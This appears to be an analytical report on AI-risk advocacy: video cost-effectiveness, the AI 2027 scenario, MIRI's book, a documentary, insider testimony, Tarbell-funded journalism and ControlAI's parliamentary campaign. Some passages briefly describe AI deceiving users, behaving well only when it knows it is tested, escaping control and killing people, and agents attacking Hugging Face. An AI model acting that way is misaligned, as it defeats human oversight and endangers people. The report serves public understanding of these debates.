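The most serious objection is that viewer-minutes are not the ultimate goal. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, wrote that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their behaviour, and that the estimate shows the "cost per view". Another commenter compared QAVM to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, rather than the number of malaria cases it prevents. The weights don't solve this, because Abramovitch chose them by judgement without testing what viewers had learned.

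Abramovitch largely agrees about the aim. He told commenters that funders are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, and he defended watch time as an imperfect proxy for these. He argued that few people have ever done anything because of a one-minute video.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, replied that in that case funders should count actions. His example is a May 2025 video by the animation channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. The video by Rational Animations and ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but, from what Trazzi heard from people at both organisations, led to far fewer emails. He suggests multiplying views by the three quality weights and by the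 number of successful requests for action per view.

Trazzi's formula favours videos that ask viewers to do something quick. It would not count a viewer who changes career three years later, and he calls the approach a bit short-sighted for this reason. He would therefore compare videos only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing the subject, prompting action or informing people who already work on it.

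80,000 Hours estimates that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* video cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour of reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. 80,000 Hours says that even the highest figure compares well with some of its other programmes, but it has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently.

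For comparison, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory calculated that his group's work in newspapers and magazines bought 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any weighting. He based this mostly on circulation figures, which he thinks may be too high, and many people who receive a magazine never open a particular article. He also estimated that the work had lastingly convinced 1.8 million people, but that number relies on the before-and-after surveys described earlier, which had no control group.

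### What happened to the estimate

Abramovitch said the post should not cause large shifts in funding, but people soon used it to raise money. In a proposal for a three-month fellowship for twenty video creators, Mox advertised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and called this "remarkable efficiency". The figure came from established channels, so it was a poor guide to what beginners would achieve.

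Abramovitch planned to extend the comparison to podcasts, books, articles and open letters, and eventually to research and lobbying. No full revision is known, though he added a few creators that readers suggested. An economics student at Berkeley then proposed to test the QAVM weights on real viewers. The student planned to hold eight watch parties with ten people each, measure what they understood, and have trained raters score about 50 videos. The student asked for $14,800 on Manifund, whose donation records show that the project received $6,060. No results are known.

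Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship with Akshyae Singh. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that the fellowship's first 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks and got an estimated seven million views. He gives neither the programme's total cost nor the time people spent watching, so its viewer-minutes per dollar can't be calculated.

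## What have books, films and written scenarios added?

Books, feature films and long written scenarios take hours to get through, so far fewer people will finish one than watch a ten-minute video, but they have room for the whole argument, including the objections. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) followed.

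### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley, published *AI 2027*, a story about how companies might build superintelligence within a few years. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar piece in 2021 about the years up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025) thinks the earlier piece could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute. His forecasting record and his break with the company therefore both gave journalists reason to listen to him.

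In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a leading American company automates programming early in 2027 and uses the new system to speed up its own research. China steals the model. Both sides are now afraid to slow down, even when researchers find signs that the newest system can't be trusted. Readers can then choose between two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

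Kokotajlo wrote the content with three colleagues, and Alexander volunteered to make it readable. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Hundreds of people reviewed drafts. The group also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Few campaigns pay people to criticise their message, and the offer made the scenario harder to dismiss as propaganda.

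The title still misled people about what the authors believed. In a footnote, they say that 2027 was roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median was somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance it won't happen that year, and the median is 2030. Someone who sees only the title will probably take 2027 as a plain prediction. Kokotajlo encouraged this reading around the launch. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes him as predicting AI better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

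The AI Futures Project reports about one million unique visitors to the website for its scenario, AI 2027, as well as a New York Times article and interviews on two well-known podcasts. The visitor count is the project's own figure and includes people who left after the first paragraph of the 71-page text. A later video adaptation by 80,000 Hours had nearly nine times as many views as the website had visitors. In China, many posts about the scenario got very few views.

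A few influential people read the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance was one of them. We don't know what he thought of it, and the administration has shown little sign of wanting to slow AI down.

The AI Futures Project also turned its research into a role-playing exercise, in which 8 to 14 people play the US president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company. It had run about 35 sessions by 2025, so between 280 and 490 people could have taken part, among them AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. That is a small audience by YouTube's standards, but each player spent four hours working out what they would do. Two players told the organisers that the exercise had led them to change careers.

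Reviewers disagreed mostly about the speed of events. Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project* says the scenario was praised for its detail, while its pace was criticised as implausible. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on Manifund that events moved substantially faster than he expected but that he found the story "scarily plausible". Nanda, who had reviewed a draft, made a small donation. Austin Chen had been unimpressed by a preview and thought too many people had shaped it, but he found the published version polished. He advised the group to hire people who could write for a wide audience rather than more researchers.

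The AI Futures Project answered criticism on its blog, where it also published a post on what it had in common with "AI as Normal Technology", a rival view that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Open letters rarely lead to exchanges like this because they contain few claims for critics to examine.

The scenario also helped the group raise money. By September 2025 the group had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The first scenario described a disaster but gave no detailed plan for avoiding it. In July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo calls the sequel a proposal, not a prediction.

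A date in the title makes a forecast memorable, but it can also discredit the forecasters. The group moved its estimates later after publication, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that by November 2026 Kokotajlo's baseline was 2027 again. Mowshowitz warns that if the date passes without superintelligence, opponents will use it against everyone who makes such forecasts. It would be wrong to treat one missed date as a refutation, since the group never said the date was certain, but most of the public will remember the date better than that caveat.

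### Why MIRI started writing for the public

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, at first wanted to speed up AI. He reversed his position when he concluded that nobody could safely control a superintelligence, according to a summary of The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025). For most of the next two decades, MIRI worked on the mathematics of building an AI that people could control.

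In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would come before research. It had decided that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the world therefore needed an international agreement to stop. It thought governments were unlikely to sign one unless politicians and voters understood why. MIRI had also found the public more receptive in 2023 than it had expected.

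The same reasoning led to blunt wording. MIRI wanted a worldwide halt and thought it should say so, rather than ask for a small measure first and hope to get more later, as campaigners often do. It thought a modest request would suggest that the danger was modest too. If people hear only that AI poses "serious risks", they may think of fraud or job losses and support rules that do nothing about superintelligence. But blunt wording may make someone who finds extinction far-fetched stop listening at once, and a person who puts the risk at 10% may not want to be associated with someone who expects everyone to die.

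### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, so nobody chooses the drives behind its behaviour. These drives may be alien to us, and this may become obvious only when the system is powerful enough to act on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, yet people invented contraception, because they had acquired a desire for sex, which used to lead to children, rather than a desire to spread their genes. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire some other drive that leads to helpful behaviour only during training. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, discusses how far this analogy holds. One weakness of the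 analogy is that engineers can test a model, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution could not inspect a human brain or plan ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the tests are of little use if a system behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

The book explains its general argument before telling a story, in the middle section, in which an AI escapes and kills everyone. It then calls for an international ban, with inspectors monitoring any large collection of advanced chips. A reader who finds the story unlikely can still accept the argument.

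Soares asked supporters to preorder the book because shops report preorders as first-week sales, which improves a book's chance of becoming a bestseller. The actor Stephen Fry and the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke provided endorsements for the cover. The book made the New York Times bestseller list. This is weak evidence that it reached new readers, because the list does not give sales figures and some early buyers were existing supporters.

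Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari in The Guardian found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron in New Scientist thought the argument was superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Adam Becker in The Atlantic argued that the book helped AI companies by exaggerating the power of their products.

The book's title leaves out a condition that MIRI's Aaron Scher included in an interview with TVW. He said superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". On this view, better methods could make it safe one day. Many people will miss that condition because they will know the title without opening the book.

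Opponents have also connected the book with violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. That doesn't prove the book caused the attack, and the book calls for governments to act through a treaty. But any campaign that tells a large audience that a few companies may soon kill everyone should expect somebody unstable to hear it, and so has good reason to condemn violence explicitly.

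### *The AI Doc*

Focus Features, a large distributor, released the 104-minute documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to the film's synopsis, director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will inherit. He interviews experts who expect catastrophe and others who expect enormous benefits. An "apocaloptimist" takes both possibilities seriously.

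A documentary framed around a worried father is easy to follow without technical knowledge. *AI Documentary Puts CEOs on the Spot*, a review on an AI news site, argues that this frame partly makes up for the interviews' shortcomings, because every answer from a chief executive starts to look like a test of character.

Roher interviewed Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did not take part. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei comparing AI development to a train that nobody can stop: "You are just going to get squished." Such an admission on camera is useful to campaigners, though it could also persuade viewers that resistance is pointless. Six months later, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down.

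The film also includes people who reject the extinction argument or care more about other harms. AInauten's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* names the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao among them, and reports that critics found the film accessible to beginners but thin for people who follow technology closely.

The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See* (2026) praises Roher's film for covering the whole debate without oversimplifying it, and urges Congress not to stay passive. Wired was harsher, according to a summary by LLMBase, which is a less reliable source than the review itself. The magazine reportedly complained that Roher let executives promise cures and climate solutions without serious questioning, and that the film barely explains how today's chatbots could develop into AI with general human abilities. If so, viewers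 hear many opinions about the danger but don't get an explanation they would need to judge it for themselves.

The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026. Studios advertise their trailers heavily, so this figure doesn't measure how many people chose to watch it or bought a ticket. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research features prominently in the trailer, and he probably reached more people through it than he could have through a research report.

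### Testimony from inside the companies

Palisade then made its own films, a set of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. It published them in September 2026 on a website, frominside.ai, after giving the news agency Reuters exclusive early access. The Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, says the speakers wanted to address the public directly, outside the echo chamber of social media.

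Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda puts it at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI says the AI companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

Insiders make good messengers because they have seen the systems and the companies at first hand, so nobody can easily tell them that they don't understand the technology. They also risk their jobs or friendships by speaking, and people tend to believe a warning more when the speaker has something to lose. Jacob Coxon's resignation had both advantages. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a copy of his post that shows 169 million views.

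Opponents can attack an insider's experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer was presumably referring to Coxon's time at Anthropic, since Coxon's post mentions three years of research there and at OpenAI.

Some journalists suspected that the 2023 statement was marketing, and current employees face the same suspicion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which marketing doesn't explain well, because such a warning seems unlikely to help sell shares. The warning needn't reflect deep conviction either, since companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

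A sincere estimate of extinction risk can still be inaccurate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Irving and Nanda have both worked at Google DeepMind, yet one's estimate is up to five times the other's, so inside knowledge doesn't settle the question. Listeners may also understand a number differently from how the speaker meant it. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, while other people think of the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* makes the plane comparison by imagining a pilot who announces that the plane has about an even chance of arriving. Engineers can use records of millions of flights to calculate how often planes crash,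 but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

The interviews also can't show how common these fears are. According to SMARTmania, Palisade says in its FAQ that members of safety teams are over-represented and that the people who agreed to speak were mainly those with something to say. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The companies have thousands of employees, so Palisade could have found a dozen worried employees even if nearly all their colleagues disagreed. Samuel Marks of Anthropic claims in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff could test this.

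The speakers also have ties to earlier campaigns. Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, runs Palisade. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, and Nanda and another speaker, Rosie Campbell, reviewed it before publication. Viewers who have read the scenario are therefore partly hearing from the same circle of people again.

Insiders are most useful as witnesses to what they have seen. Campbell says that before she left OpenAI in 2024, it was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction, which former colleagues could confirm or dispute. Several speakers say that companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution, which outsiders could check against promotions and budgets. Confidentiality agreements may limit how much detail employees can give. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google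 DeepMind complained that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details.

The speakers also disagree about the remedy. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they need a joint agreement and could slow down without one. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work reduces the danger, while Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. A campaigner who quotes their fears in support of a ban can't assume that they would support it.

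### What a longer work makes possible

A book has room to explain why engineers don't choose an AI's goals, why more testing might not help and why one company can't solve the problem alone. Short videos seldom have time for more than one or two steps of the argument, and letters rely on readers' trust in the signatories. Readers who disagree with a full argument can say which step they reject, which is much harder with a one-sentence statement. For example, critics of the scenario *AI 2027* argued about the pace of progress, while critics of the 2023 statement on extinction risk argued largely about its signatories' motives.

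Newspapers and magazines also have reviewers who cover new books and films. Even a hostile review presents the authors' views for free in a publication that readers already trust. The National Interest, for example, mostly covers foreign policy and would have had little reason to discuss another YouTube video about AI.

A new book also gives broadcasters a reason to invite its authors and a simple way to introduce them. National Public Radio introduced Soares as the book's co-author in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a report carried by WBHM. He also spoke about the book at Harvard, where a survey measured the audience's views before and after. The authors can't control what else a broadcaster includes. The radio report's headline calls people like Soares "doomers", and TVW followed Scher's warning with Yann LeCun's view that centralised control of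 AI is the greater danger.

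## How do these groups reach journalists?

Few groups can publish a book whenever they want press coverage, so they give reporters other material. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a media room on its website with a contact address, press releases, logos and short staff statements. Reporters on a tight deadline can quote these statements without interviewing anyone. FLI times its statements to the news. In September 2026, after several heads of state called for control of the most advanced AI models, its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded by demanding pressure on companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI.

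A group can also offer one outlet an exclusive, as Palisade did when it let Reuters see its interviews with AI company employees before anyone else. The outlet may then give the story more space because its rivals don't have it. Campaigners can make their case in their own words in opinion articles, such as the Existential Risk Observatory's in TIME.

New research can also become a news story. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tested whether AI systems could complete real work projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. The best system fully automated only 2.5% of the projects. A single number like this is easy to report even though it isn't frightening, and reporters have a reason to check it again whenever a new model comes out.

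Some contact with reporters never appears in print. The AI newsletter Transformer explains the usual terms in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Reporters may quote and name anyone who speaks "on the record". They may quote a source who speaks "on background", but not name them. They can't use what they are told "off the record" unless they find it out separately. A background briefing can help a reporter understand a technical danger, but readers can't judge the motives of a source they can't identify. Outsiders also can't tell how much coverage begins with such conversations.

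### From press release to print

The headline of FLI's press release for the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence announced that scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists wanted a prohibition, and that a poll showed Americans didn't want superintelligence. Editors who didn't want to cover another open letter could report the poll instead.

FLI recruited famous people to get attention, and editors chose the most famous of them for their headlines. The summary in FLI's media room lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first, then Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice. It also names two actors and a former Irish president, but not Prince Harry or his wife Meghan. Castanet's headline began with the couple. Nolan's headline began with Prince Harry and mentioned the "AI godfathers" only after Richard Branson and Bannon.

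Castanet also reported the organisers' political reason for seeking conservative signatories such as Bannon. Without that explanation, readers might take his signature to mean that the whole political right agreed.

### The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters who have the time and the knowledge of AI needed to check a press release properly. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022 after taking part in a programme for new charities. In a 2025 appeal to donors, the center argued that newsrooms lack the staff to investigate AI companies, and that companies may break their voluntary safety promises if no journalist is watching. It wants the press to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and hopes to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

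The appeal also lists journalists' scepticism about large-scale AI risks among the reasons for inadequate coverage. Tarbell thinks this scepticism persists largely because few journalists have studied the evidence closely. But a reporter could study it and remain sceptical, so Tarbell's explanation reflects its own view about AI, even if Tarbell never intervenes in an article.

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a year-long fellowship, according to its *Fellowship* page. Fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, mostly online, and then work as full-time reporters in a newsroom for nine months. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, can earn up to $135,000. Hosts have included CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Newsrooms interview candidates before the final selection, so an editor can turn down someone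 who seems more interested in campaigning than in reporting.

The Tarbell Center has changed how it describes the applicants it wants. Its *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described the ideal applicant as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, its *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". Someone sceptical of AI risk could fit the second description. But Tarbell advertised both rounds to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them already worry about AI.

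Tarbell also pays for individual stories. In June 2026 it offered journalists between $1,000 and $20,000 each, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). The grants covered six subjects, including AI companies, military and government use, jobs, and developments in China. Extinction was not one of them, though an explanatory article could cover it.

In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole news teams and programmes, and said it aimed to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a $500,000 pilot. The first two grants were $250,000 for the Power and Influence team at National Public Radio (NPR) and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose.

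Two news outlets covered the announcement of this programme differently. Semafor's summary of its exclusive, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. A day later, the trade site Talking Biz News published *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), which introduced Tarbell almost exactly as Tarbell describes itself and left out where its money comes from. One sentence refers to "our grantees", so Roush probably copied it from Tarbell's text.

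Most of that money comes from one funder. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a grants database, lists almost $26 million since 2022.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | About $39,000 | 0.2% |

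Tarbell promises that neither its funders nor its own staff direct what fellows write, and that newsrooms make all editorial decisions about the work it funds. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud at the cryptocurrency companies FTX and Alameda Research. Tarbell could easily do without that sum, so returning it doesn't show how Tarbell would handle a dispute with Coefficient Giving.

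### Complaints about donor-funded reporters

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that Tarbell received money from FLI, one of the groups in the story. The complaint was not about the article's facts. NBC then added a note to the article about the connection.

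The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has provided less than 1% of Tarbell's money. *Tarbell* (2025), FLI's own record of the grant, says the money is for story grants to established journalists, not for fellowships. The grant may not have paid any of the NBC reporter's salary. Even so, readers of an article about threats against FLI had good reason to want to know about the link, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start.

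Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of responding to its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors, though none would discuss this on the record. An executive at another Tarbell partner thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, is a former executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four fellows.

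Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops and some of their work was positive about AI or critical of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He still advised editors to be cautious about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had taken a fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, reviewed the 2025 Tarbell fellows' articles and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But the review gives no counts, and most of its examples concern present-day problems such as deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders and the energy use of data centres. Only one, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument about extinction.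 The review also doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Newspaper reporters who cover AI without Tarbell's money probably write about many of the same things.

The Examiner makes a better point about staffing. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow had started work. When a newsroom is shrinking, a salary paid from outside can keep a reporter on AI while the newsroom cuts reporters on other subjects. This changes what the newsroom covers even if nobody interferes with individual articles.

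Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile opinion piece named after its estimate of the average grant per article, makes a similar argument about story grants. A panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Choosing which proposals to fund gives them some editorial power before anything is written. Tarbell's rules don't remove this power, because they protect a story only after it has been funded. However, an editor still has to want the story, and foundations that pay for reporting on climate or education have the same kind of influence.

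Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and has been a source for several of Tarbell's journalists. He wrote that they had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters. He works on AI safety and recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, so he is not a neutral judge. But he can tell better than most readers whether an article describes his research correctly.

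OpenAI gives money to newsrooms too. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a two-year deal with the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organisations. The first phase mainly helped them use AI for tasks such as fundraising, translation and data analysis. The deal doesn't fund reporting on AI companies, but a newsroom that relies on OpenAI for funding and software may find it awkward to investigate OpenAI.

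### Newsletters for reporters and officials

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which tries to give decision-makers news and analysis about AI. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, was previously a news editor at The Economist. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving and accepts no advertising. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and was aiming for more than 40,000. By Tarbell's account, the New York Times, the Financial Times and Politico have cited it, so its reporting can also reach readers who don't know of Transformer.

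Transformer's editors openly say they believe that AI might soon reshape and endanger society. They don't claim to know how likely this is, but they think it is likely enough to take seriously. They promise to publish a range of opinions and to ask people for a response before criticising them, and they disclose when an article concerns one of their funders. Their rules on personal conflicts of interest cover romantic and financial relationships but not friendships, which is a gap because many reporters, researchers and campaigners in this field may know each other.

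The Center for AI Safety writes its AI Safety Newsletter for readers without a technical background. An issue from autumn 2025 began with the Center's study of work projects and then covered FLI's letter on superintelligence. The Center included critics' objections, but it also claimed that the range of signatories showed opinions were changing and that FLI's poll confirmed this. A single poll can't show a change, because there is nothing earlier to compare it with. Reporters who rely on the newsletter for news about AI safety should remember that the Center is a participant in the debate.

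Some specialist journalism can fund itself. Tarbell supported Kai Williams's work at the newsletter Understanding AI until the newsletter's owner took over his salary, according to the newsletter's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. Such a reporter depends on readers instead of a foundation, which removes one conflict of interest but creates pressure to write what subscribers will pay for.

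### How do news media cover extinction risk?

There is little research on how much news coverage discusses extinction by AI, or how often that coverage quotes a sceptic. Many researchers have analysed news about AI, but *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) concludes that this literature doesn't engage with the risks. The paper also found that nobody had explored how political the debate about AI risk had become in the news, and set out to compare outlets by country and political position.

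*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses a sample of about 12,400 articles, including 7,983 from the United States, 2,114 from Britain and 1,255 from India. The Guardian published 38% of the British articles and the Times of India published 47% of the Indian ones, so an apparent difference between the two countries could be a difference between the two newspapers. In the United States, Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC published 30% of the articles, and these outlets have more reason than most to treat AI as a business story.

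The researchers use a list of risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One broad category includes both AI that pursues goals against human wishes and systems that are merely unreliable or hard to explain. An article about a chatbot's mistakes could fall into the same category as one about human extinction. To measure coverage of extinction, researchers would have to count articles about it separately.

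We know a little more about whom journalists quote. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites 2019 research covering 30 years of US and British news, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries. ChatGPT has since brought many new voices into the debate. If reporters still return to the same few people, one warning from Hinton may help a campaign more than a hundred signatures from less famous researchers. A sceptic as well known as Yann LeCun can get similar attention for the opposite view.

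*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* also points out that most people get their news from free websites rather than quality outlets behind a paywall, so studies of elite newspapers can miss much of what the public reads. For the same reason, a Tarbell fellow at Bloomberg or The Information, both of which charge for most of their articles, may reach investors and officials but few of the people who answer the Observatory's awareness surveys.

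## How do these groups reach lawmakers?

Campaigners can reach lawmakers directly by asking for a meeting. ControlAI, the British group that sponsored some of the videos described earlier, has built its main campaign on such meetings. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence everywhere. Under its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI drafts specific laws, then tries to inform everyone with a role in passing them and asks each person to take a public position.

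### How a briefing works

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 post by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed account of the British campaign. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They acknowledge the conflict of interest, and ControlAI was able to comment on their draft.

The campaign started in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. It works like this:

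1. ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have never met and offer a briefing.
2. An adviser meets the politician, online or in person, and explains the extinction risk from superintelligence. ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of it.
3. The adviser asks the politician to sign a short statement. ControlAI then shows the politician's name and photograph on its website.
4. Some supporters go further and speak in a debate, propose an amendment or introduce a bill. ControlAI helps with the text.

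About three people at ControlAI do this work in Britain. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed on to the campaign. Of the politicians who did not already support it when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. That would be roughly 80 people, so around 45 of the 125 must have signed by email or before a meeting.

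One in two is a high success rate, but politicians who agree to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. Outsiders can check the signatures but not the number of meetings, because British MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet.

### What the supporters signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. It says specialised AI benefits growth and public services, but warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

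ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement doesn't mention one. A Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to do what Labour had promised. The post by lgonza still rates signing as a high level of commitment, which seems generous, since a signature doesn't bind anyone to vote for a particular bill. The first signers did run some risk of ridicule, because at the time only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

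Supporters also have different priorities. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviews Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there. She warns of an existential threat but also complains that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She would count large investments in British AI as part of her success.

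ControlAI's campaign gained supporters fastest in its first year. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported more than 100 in December 2025, an average of about eight a month. ControlAI gained about five a month over the next five months, and in August 2026 it still gave the total as "125+", even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. ControlAI may not have updated the number, or the most willing politicians may have signed first.

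### How does this compare with other campaigns?

The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest at gaining supporters. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but no faster if we count only MPs.

| Supporters | ControlAI, 16 months | Per year | Zero Hour, about 5.5 years | Per year |
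|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | About 47 | 35 | 192 | 35 |
| Members of the House of Lords | About 46 | 35 | 54 | 10 |
| Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | 32 | 24 | Not counted | – |

Members of the House of Lords don't face elections, so they risk less by supporting an unusual cause. The speed at which ControlAI has gained MPs' support is still impressive, because hardly any of them knew about superintelligence beforehand, whereas Parliament had already passed a climate law before the Zero Hour campaign began. But signature counts don't measure whether a campaign changes the law. Another climate campaign, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the law it wanted within three and a half years.

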